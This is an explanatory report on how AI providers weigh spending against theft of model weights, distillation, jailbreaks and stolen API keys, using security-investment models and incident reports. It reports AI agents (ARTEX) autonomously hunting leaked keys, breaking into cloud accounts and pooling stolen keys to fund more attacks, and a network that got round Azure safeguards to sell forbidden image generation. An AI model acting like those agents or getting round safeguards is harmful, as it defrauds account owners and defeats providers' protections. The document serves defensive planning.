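# Defending AI Systems Against Repeated Theft and Misuse: What Pays and When

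## What is attacked, and four ways to respond

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models and sell access to them. The most capable current models are called frontier models, and the company that runs a model for customers is its provider. Other people repeatedly try to copy these models, use them without paying, or get help from them that the provider forbids. Most providers could not afford to stop all of it, so they have to decide how much to spend, on which defence, against whom, and which losses to accept. Shops have long faced a version of this problem and are a useful comparison for its simpler parts.

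### What a provider owns

The most valuable asset is the file containing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. There are often a trillion or more of them, and whoever holds the file can run the model without its owner. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, explained why a thief would want it. Training takes data, skilled people and enormous computing power, and reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4, an OpenAI model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a trained model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens at the time (a token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of a word). A thief avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model, with none of the owner's restrictions or monitoring.

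Ordinary customers never receive the weights. They get answers from the model through an app or an API, the interface that connects their software to the model. Those answers are worth taking too, because a developer can train another model on them. This is called distillation, and it is legitimate in itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains that AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation becomes adversarial when a rival does it against the owner's wishes. American officials complain that foreign firms use it to release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). How much a copier gains is disputed, and Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, an essay on protecting AI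 systems from theft, thinks people sometimes overstate it.

Computing capacity is the third asset. Models run on specialised chips in data centres. This capacity is scarce, and an interviewee in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* pointed out that a provider without it has nothing to sell. Someone who steals a customer's API key (the string of characters that identifies a paying account) can use that capacity at someone else's expense.

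Attackers also target abilities that the provider restricts. A model may know enough to help with a biological weapon or a break-in to a computer network, and its safeguards should block such help. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to help anyway. Sometimes a provider restricts access to a whole model. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview only a limited release, and Fortune (2026) described how outsiders reached it, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic has separate standards for misuse and for theft of weights, which makes sense because a jailbreaker usually comes in as a customer, while a thief of weights has to get into the company's machines.

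### Who attacks

Fraudsters want free computing to use or resell. Rival companies mostly want outputs. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models on a large scale, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

Insiders already have access to the organisation's buildings. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who disagreed on much but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. In a recent example, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026, accused of hiding a recorder in a conference room. AP's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had no indication that he took model weights.

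States have the most money and patience. Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, reportedly cost around a billion dollars, a figure Brundage uses to show what a determined government will spend. RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to military takeover.

People who seek forbidden help from AI systems include criminals, the curious, and a fair number who just enjoy beating the safeguards. Groups of attackers also overlap in practice. A contractor can let in outsiders, and a company can copy a rival's AI system while its government watches and does nothing.

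### Four responses

A shopkeeper who keeps losing razors to shoplifters can do roughly four things about it, and a model provider has the same four.

**Hardening** is spending that makes an attack slower or less likely to succeed. The shop puts the razors in a locked cabinet. The provider requires a second proof of identity when staff log in, or runs a classifier, a smaller model that flags suspicious requests and answers. *Walgreens admits locking up shampoo and toothpaste hurts sales* (Meyersohn, CNN, January 2025) reported that companies and analysts knew of nothing as effective against theft as locked cabinets.

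**Relocation** means moving the asset, or access to it, to a place or group that is harder for the attacker to reach. The shop keeps its razors behind the pharmacist's counter, or closes the branch with the worst losses. A provider can offer a risky model only to a few chosen organisations, or move its computers to another country.

**Deterrence** makes an attack not worth attempting, by making it harder or more expensive, reducing the gain, or threatening a penalty. The shop prosecutes thieves and posts a notice of this policy. It can also attach ink tags that ruin a garment if forced off, leaving the thief with nothing worth having. Anthropic is similarly developing changes that make its models' answers less useful for distillation (training a copy) without making them worse for honest customers. Deterrence overlaps with hardening, since a visible lock also deters, but it succeeds by preventing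 attempts rather than making them fail.

Threats need someone to carry them out, and shops often doubt that anyone will. In a survey behind the National Retail Federation's *Retailers See Fraud Schemes Evolve as Shoplifting Declines, NRF Study Finds* (2026), 63% of retailers said they reported fewer than half of thefts to the police, and 54% cited weak follow-through by law enforcement as a reason.

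**Tolerating losses** means accepting some successful attacks because preventing them would cost more than they do. In the same survey, 60% gave small losses, or losses below the legal threshold for a serious crime, as a reason for not calling the police. Retail "shrink", which is stock lost to outside theft and other causes, hardly changed as a share of sales for a decade. KQED, the San Francisco broadcaster, reported 1.6% in 2019, 2020 and 2022, and around 1.4% in other years. A retailer that knows this rate and plans for it is choosing to tolerate the losses. Brundage takes the same view of AI. He wants very strong protection for some models but does not want to go through endless steps to use ChatGPT.

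### Where the attackers go next

When one target is hardened, attackers may move to a weaker one. Criminologists call this displacement, and it can mean a different street, hour, method or crime. The American retailers may be an example. They counted 12.4% fewer shoplifting incidents in 2025 than in 2024, which the Federation partly credits to better security systems and staff training. Over the same period, 69% of them reported more phone scams and 42% reported more gift card theft or fraud. The survey doesn't show whether the same thieves switched crimes. Phone scams might have grown anyway, and the figures come from 66 companies through a trade body that is lobbying for a law on organised retail crime.

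The wider evidence shows that preventing crime in one place does not always move it elsewhere, contrary to common belief. Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of crime-prevention projects, which contained 574 observations. They found displacement in 26% of the observations. In 27% they found the reverse, called diffusion of benefits, in which crime also fell in places the project had not touched. In a guide for police, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing likewise advises treating the two as equally likely.

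It is less clear that this carries over to AI. A shoplifter is limited to the few streets they know and can walk to. A company that distils models often buys access from resellers, and Anthropic reports that these resellers offer Claude alongside other providers' models, so changing targets may take very little effort. The shop with the new cabinet also benefits even if every thief is displaced to the shop next door, but the neighbourhood as a whole does not. Anthropic says it shares technical signs of distillation with other AI companies and cloud providers, which is one way to keep a blocked attacker from moving to a competitor.

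### What each side pays

Defences can slow a company's work, and this is often a bigger burden than the expense of building them. Brundage considers lost speed the main drawback of security for AI companies. If fewer employees can access the weights, fewer can contribute to the work. If teams may not share what they know, fewer people look at each problem. Staff complain about having to use a company phone, and in a tight labour market they can leave for a competitor. A measure that slowed research by half would be untenable for a company only a few months ahead of its rivals, so he expects companies to tighten security gradually and stop short of what would keep out the most capable states.

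Some defences also cost money every time they run. A classifier that reads every request uses computing power on each one, and nearly all of them come from honest people. It will also block some of those people by mistake. If one request in 100,000 is hostile and the classifier wrongly blocks one honest request in 200, it will block about 500 honest requests for each hostile one it receives, however good it is at catching hostile ones.

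Walgreens, an American pharmacy chain, kept locking up products even though its chief executive told investors that it sells fewer of them when it does. Meyersohn reports that chains would rather lose some sales than lose the goods, and that cabinets cost less than extra staff and guards, which might make a store unprofitable. Analysts warned him that the cabinets also push shoppers towards Amazon. An AI provider whose safeguards annoy users faces the same risk, since they can usually switch to another model easily.

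Attackers spend money and time and risk getting caught, but how much varies widely. A jailbreaker may need only an evening. A firm that distils a model has to buy accounts and pay for many answers. An employee who steals risks prison, while a company in a country that does not extradite risks fairly little. States' costs are the hardest to estimate. RAND warns against asking what an attack would cost from scratch, because a state builds its tools and access in advance and reuses them many times, so one more attack costs little.

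### Why repetition changes the sum

A single $20 theft matters little to a shop, but 25 a month add up to $6,000 a year. If a locked cabinet would cost $3,000 a year to maintain and $5,000 a year in lost profit on sales, the shop should leave the shelf open. If thefts double, it should lock the shelf. These figures are invented, but the method is general. When attacks recur, both losses and defences should be counted per year, because the cost of one incident doesn't show how many there will be.

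Repetition also gives the attacker chances to improve. When Anthropic bans a distiller's account, a new one takes its place. When it released a new model during one campaign, the firm running the campaign redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Even an attacker who learns nothing benefits from persistence. RAND scores the feasibility of a single operation, and it notes that many attempts raise the odds that one succeeds. With a 2% chance of success per attempt and 20 independent attempts a year, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Over five years it is about 87%.

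Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study a defender who also learns, by continually finding and repairing holes. The defender eventually closes them all if the number of possible attacks is finite, every open one has a lasting chance of being found, and repairs work and aren't undone by later updates. These conditions are demanding, because further training can undo a model's earlier safety training and products keep growing in ways that let in new attacks. For example, once models could take in very long inputs, people began jailbreaking them by filling the input with examples of the behaviour they wanted. If the set of attacks keeps growing, the defender still closes each hole eventually, but some hole can be open at any given moment.

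Majumdar and Chavan also distinguish finding holes before an attacker does from repairing them after a break-in. Faster repair shortens an attacker's time inside but does not make a break-in less likely. Whether it is worth paying for depends on what the attacker can do in that time.

### Losses that stop and losses that don't

A recurring loss stops when the attacker loses access. Stolen computing is the clearest example, since a fraudster using a stolen account costs the provider money every hour until the provider closes the account. Quick detection is therefore very valuable, and a provider can reasonably tolerate some losses, because heavy losses one week don't make losses inevitable for the rest of the year.

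A loss is irreversible when a single successful attack makes it permanent. Copied weights are the clearest example, because nobody can recall the file and fixing the vulnerability afterwards protects only the next model. RAND counted at least one such leak by 2024, arguably two, among the most capable models of their time, and notes that guarding particular copies has no value once a model is public. Brundage's remark that attackers need to succeed only once applies to weights, but much less to stolen computing, where the fraudster has to keep succeeding.

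Distillation and jailbreaks fall in between. Banning a rival's accounts stops it from collecting new answers, but it keeps those it already has. Banning a jailbreaker ends the conversation, but the jailbreaker keeps any usable weapon instructions it contained. So for each attack, a provider has to ask how much an intruder can take before anyone notices, and whether what was taken keeps its value. A stolen model will lose commercial value as better ones appear, but it may stay useful much longer to someone planning an attack.

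Brundage would therefore spend heavily on protecting weights. He suspects that protecting most of a company's research ideas would cost too much, since an engineer can remember one and pass it on in a sentence or two. Weights are easier to protect because they are files of several terabytes that few people need to handle directly. His goal is to make stealing them cost much more than training a comparable model from scratch, not to make theft impossible.

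## When it pays to harden, deter or accept the loss

Brundage's target for weights sets how much a theft should cost the attacker. The economic model that most later work builds on starts from the defender's costs. In that model, the threat is fixed whatever the defender does, and the defender chooses how much protection to buy.

### Spending against a fixed threat

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, considered a firm with one set of information to protect. A breach happens with probability v and costs the firm L, so the firm expects to lose vL if it spends nothing more on security. In *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later account of the model, L is the value of the information. If the firm spends z dollars on extra security, the probability of a breach becomes S(z, v), the "breach probability function". Each extra dollar lowers this probability,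 but by less than the dollar before it.

The firm wants to minimize security spending plus the remaining expected loss, z + S(z, v)·L. It should keep spending until the next dollar reduces expected loss by only one dollar.

Suppose a breach would cost a firm $1 million and has a 40% chance of happening, so the expected loss is $400,000. Suppose the first $100,000 of security halves that chance, and further spending follows one of Gordon and Loeb's functions, S = v/(αz + 1). After $100,000, the chance is 20% and the expected total cost is $300,000, made up of $100,000 in spending and $200,000 in expected losses. A second $100,000 would lower the chance to about 13% and reduce the expected loss by only about $67,000, so the firm should stop at the first. If it spent $400,000, it would still face an 8% chance of a breach and an expected total cost of $480,000, which is worse than having no extra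 security.

In this example the best budget is 25% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb found that the best budget never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%, for the two families of functions they studied. According to Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, Baryshnikov and Lelarge independently proved that the bound holds for every "log-convex" function. With such a function, each extra dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk as the dollar before it, or a smaller one.

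Let z\* be the best budget, and let k be the fraction of the remaining risk that the last dollar removes. That dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, so the remaining expected loss must be 1/k. Every earlier dollar removed at least the fraction k of the risk remaining at that point, so the expected loss before any spending was at least e^(kz\*)/k. The budget as a share of the original expected loss is therefore at most kz\*·e^(−kz\*). Since x·e^(−x) is at most 1/e for any x, the best budget is at most 1/e of the original expected loss.

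The bound fails when security works only once it is nearly complete. If a $300,000 system would remove the whole $400,000 expected loss and anything cheaper would remove none of it, the firm should buy the system, even though it costs 75% of the expected loss. Other researchers have constructed examples in which the best budget is half the expected loss, or close to all of it. Protecting weights may be a similar case, because closing 30 of the 38 routes on RAND's list may achieve little against a thief who can use any of the other eight.

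Gordon and Loeb also found that the most vulnerable information isn't always the best place to spend. In their second family of breach functions, S = v^(αz + 1), S is the chance of a breach after spending z on added security, v is the chance without it, and α measures how effective the spending is. Spending enough to double the exponent lowers a 50% chance of a breach to 25%, but a 99% chance only to 98%.

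The larger limitation is that the model leaves out how attackers respond to a firm's defenses. In the model, a firm that halves its breach probability halves its expected loss, because attackers neither try harder nor give up.

### Attackers who count their own costs

Ebel and Mitra model an attacker who reacts to the defense, adapting a weapons-deployment model developed at the RAND Corporation around 1951. The defender spends first, which lowers the chance s that any single attempt succeeds. The attacker sees the result and chooses how many attempts, y, to make at a cost of c each. A single success is worth G to the attacker, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − s)^y.

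If s is below 1 − e^(−c/G), an attempt costs more than its expected return, so the attacker does best by making none. This threshold is close to c/G when the prize G is much larger than the cost c of an attempt. Ebel and Mitra call the cost of lowering s to this threshold the "price of deterrence".

One of their examples, converted to dollars, shows the difference the attacker's reaction makes. A breach costs the defender $10,000 and is worth the same to the attacker. Each attempt costs the attacker $1,000 and succeeds 75% of the time if the system is undefended.

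| Defender's policy | Spending | Chance per attempt | Attempts | Chance of a breach | Defender's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing | $0 | 75% | 1.9 | 93% | $9,300 |
| Spend what suits a passive attacker | $1,700 | 27% | 3.6 | 69% | $8,600 |
| Pay the price of deterrence | $6,900 | 9.5% | 0 | 0% | $6,900 |

The middle row sets the budget by Gordon and Loeb's method. At that budget, each attempt is much less likely to succeed, and the attacker responds by making nearly twice as many. Ebel and Mitra compare this stage to an arms race. As the defender spends more, attempts peak when each has about a 24% chance of success, then fall, and stop at the deterrence threshold. Full deterrence costs 92% of what the defender would expect to lose to a single attempt, far above Gordon and Loeb's 37% limit.

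The defender's best policy is always to pay for full deterrence, spend less than that, or spend nothing, and it can change abruptly. For example, with $100,000 at stake on each side and attempts costing $10,000, the defender should pay for full deterrence if the system's initial vulnerability is below about 80% and spend nothing if it is higher. A very weak system is expensive to make safe, and a partial improvement mostly attracts more attempts. Full deterrence is best over a wider range when the defender's potential loss, relative to its cost of effort, is far larger than the attacker's potential gain relative to its own.

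### A race to find the hole

Ebel and Mitra's defender improves the system once and then waits, but an AI provider keeps testing its systems for holes and ending break-ins. Majumdar and Chavan assign a separate cost to each of these activities. Their model is a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a level of testing and repair, and the attacker observes it before deciding how hard to search for holes.

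Suppose a flaw in a provider's billing system lets outsiders run its models without paying. Both v and L are now weekly amounts.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Attacker's gain for each week inside | $40,000 |
| c_A | Attacker's cost for one unit of search effort | $10,000 |
| r | Weekly rate at which one unit of effort finds the hole | 0.1 |
| L | Provider's loss for each week the attacker is inside | $200,000 |
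| m | Weekly rate at which the provider finds and closes the hole first | 0.2 before extra spending |
| μ | Weekly rate at which the provider ends a break-in | 0.5 |

At a rate of 0.2 a week, the provider needs five weeks on average to find the hole. At a rate of 0.5, a break-in lasts two weeks on average.

An attacker who buys a units of effort finds the hole at rate ra, and finds it before the provider with probability ra/(ra + m). Finding it first is worth v/μ, which here is $80,000 for an average of two weeks inside. The attacker's expected profit is $80,000 × ra/(ra + m) − $10,000 × a. When m is 0.2, the attacker does best by buying two units of effort for $20,000. The two sides then search equally fast, so the attacker has a 50% chance of winning and an expected profit of $20,000.

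To keep the attacker out altogether, the provider has to make even the first bit of searching unprofitable. When effort is small, each unit adds about r/m to the chance of winning a prize of v/μ. Searching does not pay if that gain, vr/(mμ), is no more than c_A. Rearranged, the condition for deterrence is:

m·μ ≥ vr/c_A

The right-hand side is 0.4 in the example. With a repair rate μ of 0.5, the provider must raise its discovery rate m to 0.8, which means finding such holes in about nine days instead of five weeks. The condition depends on the product of the two rates, so a provider that repairs twice as fast needs only half the discovery rate. The provider can also deter attackers with a credible threat of prosecution, which raises c_A, or by moving the asset somewhere harder to search, which lowers r.

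### When deterrence is worth its price

Whether the provider should pay for deterrence depends on the price of discovery, which Majumdar and Chavan call κ. This is the cost of raising m by one a week with automated testing or hired testers, whichever finds more holes per dollar. For a fixed repair rate, their Theorem 10 divides the possible prices into three ranges.

If κ is at most Lc_A/(2vr), which is $250,000 in the example, the provider should buy exactly enough discovery to deter the attacker. When κ is $200,000, raising m from 0.2 to 0.8 costs $120,000. Doing nothing would leave a 50% chance of a break-in that costs $400,000 on average, for an expected loss of $200,000.

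If κ is above $500,000, the provider should add nothing and accept that expected loss. In general, this upper limit is (L/μ)/(2√(M·m₀)), where m₀ is the starting discovery rate and M is the rate required for deterrence.

Between the two limits, the provider should buy some protection even though attacks will continue. If a break-in would cost the provider $400,000, the best discovery rate is 0.3125, which leaves a 37.5% probability of a break-in. The provider spends $45,000 on protection and expects to lose $150,000, a total of $195,000, compared with $240,000 for full deterrence. Each increase in the discovery rate prevents less loss than the one before, so only the first part of the increase is worth buying in this case.

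At $400,000, the best policy costs $195,000 in total and accepting the loss costs $200,000. The $5,000 difference is well within the error of any real estimate of these quantities. At $200,000, the best policy saves $80,000. Estimating κ carefully therefore matters most when discovery is cheap enough for deterrence to be a serious option.

Majumdar and Chavan then let the provider buy faster repair too. Suppose discovery costs $400,000 a unit, as before, and raising the repair rate μ by one a week costs $100,000. The best policy is to leave discovery unchanged and cut the average break-in from two weeks to about six days. This costs about $62,000, lowers the chance of a break-in to 25%, and reduces the total cost to about $107,000. Break-ins become rarer because the attacker gains less from each one and so searches less. For stolen accounts, changing keys more often is one way to shorten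 break-ins.

If discovery and repair are both worth paying for and attacks continue, a lower price for repair does not change the probability of a break-in. The provider buys more repair and less discovery, and break-ins get shorter. A provider that reports only the number of break-ins would see no improvement, even though its losses had fallen.

### When attacks become cheaper

If a unit of search effort costs the attacker $2,500 instead of $10,000, and nothing else changes, the discovery rate needed for deterrence rises from 0.8 to 3.2 a week, which means finding holes in about two days. The highest price at which deterrence is worth buying falls from $250,000 to $62,500. The table shows the provider's best policy at four prices, with repair fixed at two weeks.

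| Price of discovery | Attacker's effort costs $10,000 a unit | Attacker's effort costs $2,500 a unit |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Deter, for $30,000 | Deter, for $150,000 |
| $200,000 | Deter, for $120,000 | Spend $22,500; 69% chance of a break-in |
| $400,000 | Spend $45,000; 37.5% chance | Spend nothing; 75% chance |
| $600,000 | Spend nothing; 50% chance | Spend nothing; 75% chance |

When the cost of an attack falls to $200,000, the provider's least expensive response is to cut its security budget from $120,000 to $22,500, for a total cost of $297,500. Doing nothing would cost slightly more, an expected $300,000, and deterrence would now cost $600,000.

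Repair holds up better. In the $400,000 row, a provider that could buy faster repair at $100,000 a unit would lower its total cost from $300,000 to about $172,000. Majumdar and Chavan found the same pattern in calculations that use made-up units and no real attack data. When they cut the attacker's cost to an eighth of its starting value, the best defence put all its new money into repair, for a total cost of 4.10 units, compared with 6.57 for a defender who could buy only discovery.

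Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, argue that AI is making attacks cheaper before it helps defenders much. One of their examples is FraudGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals for $200 a month. Many AI tools built for defence also work for attack, since a program that finds holes in a company's software will find them for anyone who runs it. Attackers can also tolerate unreliable tools, because they can retry a failed attack or choose another target. For defenders, one missed intrusion or a patch that breaks a working system can do serious damage.

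Repairs also take time to reach the machines that need them. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospital systems, and attackers can study a published patch to learn how to break into systems that don't have it yet. They also raise the possibility that AI tools, whose results vary from run to run, will lead attackers and defenders to different holes in the same software. In Majumdar and Chavan's terms, the defender could then find many holes while m stayed low for the one the attacker was about to use.

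Guo and colleagues predict that AI will favour attackers in the short term and possibly defenders later, because they expect the benefits to defenders to take longer. They note that large organisations have more computing power and expertise than most attackers, and that AI developers can give defenders early access to new models. As defenders use AI to find and fix holes, the remaining ones should become harder to find, and AI may make it practical to prove mathematically that some software is free of certain flaws. Models have become far more capable since they wrote in 2025, which helps both sides.

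The worked example shows why it matters whose costs AI cuts first. If AI cut the provider's cost of discovery from $200,000 to $50,000 and the attacker's cost from $10,000 to $2,500 at the same time, the provider would still choose deterrence, though it would cost $150,000 instead of $120,000. If only the attacker's cost had fallen, the provider would give up on deterrence and face a 69% chance of a break-in. Guo and colleagues' argument is strongest for organisations like the hospitals, which run many old systems. An AI provider runs its main product on its own servers and can update a classifier for every customer at once, so it should be able to shorten the dangerous period.

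### Waiting to see where attackers go

In all three models, the defender has good information about the threat. In practice, a provider may know of 20 ways to attack it without knowing which is cheapest for the attacker. Böhme and Moore (2010) studied this problem in a model they call the iterated weakest link. The defender knows what each countermeasure costs but can only estimate what each attack costs. The attacker knows the real costs and uses the cheapest attack that makes a profit. The defender then blocks it, and the attacker moves to the next cheapest.

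In one example, an asset worth $1 million faces 25 possible attacks, and each successful attack costs the defender $25,000. With perfect information, the defender should block 11 attacks at the start and will never suffer one. Under moderate uncertainty, a defender who can choose only once should block 12, while one who can add protection later should start with 9.

A defender who can wait before adding more countermeasures suffers attacks in 6.1% of rounds, compared with 2.4% for one who has only one chance to choose them. But the patient defender earns a higher net return on security spending, 53% compared with 31%, because it spends less on blocking attacks that nobody would have tried. When uncertainty is high, a defender with only one chance should block nothing, and then suffers an attack in every round. One who can wait starts with seven countermeasures and suffers attacks in about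 16% of rounds.

Böhme and Moore conclude that some breaches are a side effect of sensible spending rather than a sign of incompetence. They caution that protecting more at the start is worthwhile when defences have large upfront costs and uncertainty is moderate. They also note that their model counts only the defender's own losses, so a choice that suits the company may be bad for everyone else its breaches affect.

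British payment cards are a real example. Banks replaced signatures with PINs, and fraud in shops fell as they had expected. Criminals then copied British cards and used them in foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection, and fraud in purchases made without the physical card rose much further than the banks had forecast. Many banks responded with card readers that checked PINs for online payments as well. They had not known in advance which weak point the criminals would choose, and they learned from the fraud where to spend next.

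Waiting works here because each loss is small, at $25,000 or 2.5% of the asset's value, and shows the defender which attack to block. Theft of computing power is similar. But a theft of model weights can't be undone, so what the defender learns from it comes too late to protect that model.

Majumdar and Chavan's race can be adapted to a loss of this kind, where the attacker needs only one success and gains a fixed amount V however quickly the provider throws them out. Faster repair then has no deterrent effect, and deterrence requires m ≥ Vr/c_A. If r is 0.1, c_A is $10,000 and a stolen file is worth $10 million, the provider would need an m of 100 a week. It would have to find each hole within about an hour and 40 minutes, which is hardly realistic. With m at 0.8, a unit of search effort would have to cost the attacker $1.25 million. Raising the attacker's costs is therefore the more promising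 way to protect weights, which agrees with Brundage's target.

### How far to trust the numbers

These models assume that attackers want money and can estimate their chances. That assumption fits a fraudster who resells stolen computing fairly well. A low chance of success may not deter people who jailbreak models for fun. A government may value access to a model at many times its market price, and if v is ten times higher, m·μ has to be ten times higher too. Ebel and Mitra suggest planning for the worst case when the attacker might be irrational. A provider can still make such attackers fail, but it should not count on deterring them from trying.

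A defence also deters only attackers who know about it. Suppose the provider pays $120,000 to raise m to 0.8, but the attacker believes it is still 0.2 and buys the usual two units of effort. The attack has a 20% chance of success, so the provider's expected loss is $80,000 and its total cost is $200,000, the same as if it had done nothing. The spending saves money here only if the attacker stays away. Companies have good reasons to keep the details of their security private, but they can publish how quickly they close accounts or fix reported holes. Bluffing might also work for a while. Ebel and Mitra point out that either side could gain by spreading false estimates of what a breach is worth, though an attacker who can test a defence cheaply will soon find out how strong it is.

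Majumdar and Chavan also assume, as they note, that the attacker buys all the search effort in advance. An attacker who rents computing by the hour can stop paying as soon as the provider closes the hole. Better discovery then shortens the search and reduces the attacker's bill in the same proportion as the chance of success, so searching is profitable whenever vr/μ is greater than the weekly cost of a unit of effort, whatever the value of m. In the example, vr/μ is $8,000. An attacker paying $2,500 a week for each unit would search however good the provider was at finding holes, and one paying $10,000 would never start. Discovery would still prevent many break-ins, but only faster repair or more expensive attacks would deter attackers. This version seems closer to attacks that use AI, and it is another reason to spend on repair when attacks are cheap.

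The race also covers only one hole at a time, and a provider has many. If three separate holes each carry a 37.5% chance of a break-in, the chance of at least one break-in is 76%. But one testing team can look for all of them, which lowers the cost of finding each one.

One repair may also stop more than one attack. Majumdar and Chavan calculate how long random testing takes to cover a fixed set of attacks when each round tries one. With 1,000 possible attacks and a separate repair for each, it takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and one repair fixes a whole family, it takes about 29. A provider that blocks the exact wording of a jailbreak is repairing attacks one at a time, and should put more effort into finding out why the jailbreak worked.

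If half of all repairs fail, a provider has to find holes twice as fast to reach the same m. Majumdar and Chavan recommend adding every confirmed attack to a test set and checking each new version of the defence against the whole set. The set should also include harmless requests that the defence must let through, because otherwise a filter that blocked everything would pass. Their investment model leaves out the cost of blocking honest users, so it underestimates the cost of hardening.

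## Stolen keys and accounts: limiting a loss that recurs

Security researchers call the use of a stolen API key to run AI models "LLMjacking", after large language models (LLMs). The key's owner gets the bill, and its size depends mostly on how long the key keeps working and how fast the thief can spend. Rivals who copy models also misuse accounts, but they often open their own under false names.

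### How keys get out

Many keys leak because developers publish them by mistake. A program needs its key to reach the model, and developers sometimes write the key into the code and post it on GitHub, a site for sharing software. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such leaks, counted 28.65 million new keys, passwords and other secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026). That was 34% more than in 2024.

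Deleting a leaked key from the code doesn't help, because GitHub keeps every earlier version. The key works until someone revokes it, and often nobody does. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked.

AI coding tools have created a new way for secrets to leak. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, asks permission before it runs a command, and a developer can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". The tool then saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that Apiiro, a security company, found 2,539 secrets in public copies of these files, and that keys for AI models were among the most common.

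Some thieves steal keys directly from machines. On 17 November 2026, someone published two poisoned versions of Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, which developers download about 190,000 times a month. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the added code collected keys and passwords whenever the Python programming language started, even if nobody used the toolkit. Other thieves find keys in public places online. Sysdig, a security company, traced one break-in to working cloud keys in a public storage folder. The intruder used them to run AI models at the victim's expense.

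### Agents that harvest keys

Searching public code for keys used to take some skill and patience. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (November 2026) reported that attackers were using AI agents to do it. They used ARTEX, a free program in which an operator states a goal in plain language and agents plan and carry out the attack. In one case, an agent found a leaked secret on GitHub, signed in to the owner's Microsoft cloud account, and began copying data from the account's store of passwords and keys five minutes after the search started. Some of its requests failed because they used the wrong software version, and it corrected them in about 28 seconds without human help.

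ARTEX appeared in July 2026 as a tool for authorised security tests. Its author withdrew the code in October, after attackers had started using it, but by then others had made more than 12,000 copies, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). The agents Microsoft followed took keys for AI services as well as other secrets. GitGuardian gave an ARTEX agent a test project with nine hidden keys. The agent began searching within 13 seconds, even when its instructions never mentioned keys, and found eight of the nine in every run where it investigated.

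Amazon then found a campaign that used stolen keys to fund the theft of more. MadPot, its network of decoy servers, received requests from ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November 2026, and CJ Moses of Amazon wrote that these requests contained the agents' working memory. The agents were raiding "gateways", programs in which a company stores its keys for several AI providers. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, they tested each stolen key and added the working ones to a shared pool, which paid for the AI models that hunted for more keys. The agents' notes listed hundreds of targets, though Amazon cautioned that the attackers had not necessarily breached all of them.

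Stolen computing weakens the previous section's case for deterring attackers by making their searches unprofitable, because an attacker who uses it pays almost nothing to search. Only the defender's ability to end or limit the abuse still matters much. Attacks also come sooner. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) reports that half of Amazon's new AI decoys now receive their first attack within 107 minutes, compared with 19.5 hours two years earlier.

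### What the thieves sell, and who pays

An early experiment showed that many buyers want sexual role-play. In June 2024 Permiso, another security company, deliberately posted one of its own Amazon keys on GitHub and recorded its use. Strangers tried the key within minutes, but heavy use began only about 40 days later, with more than 75,000 prompts in two days. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reported that nearly all of them were sexual role-play, which suggested that someone was running a paid chatbot on the key. Amazon had warned Permiso on the day the key went up, so a real customer who cancelled it that week would have lost very little.

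Sysdig estimated in the same year that a stolen account could cost its owner more than $46,000 a day. That maximum assumes the thief runs an expensive model up to its usage limits, and most victims probably lose less. Prices and models have changed considerably since.

The bill goes first to the customer. When reporters asked Amazon about the break-in that Sysdig traced, it said that its services had worked as designed and that customers should secure their own accounts, according to HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time*. If a provider forgives the charge, it has given away computing capacity it could have sold.

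### Storm-2139

Microsoft has pursued the resellers themselves. In 2024 it found a network, which it named Storm-2139, selling access to customers' accounts on Azure, the cloud service through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. The network collected keys that customers had exposed publicly, altered the service to get round its safeguards, and sold access with instructions for making forbidden images, including sexual images of celebrities. Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation* reports that some members wrote the tools and others supplied them to paying users.

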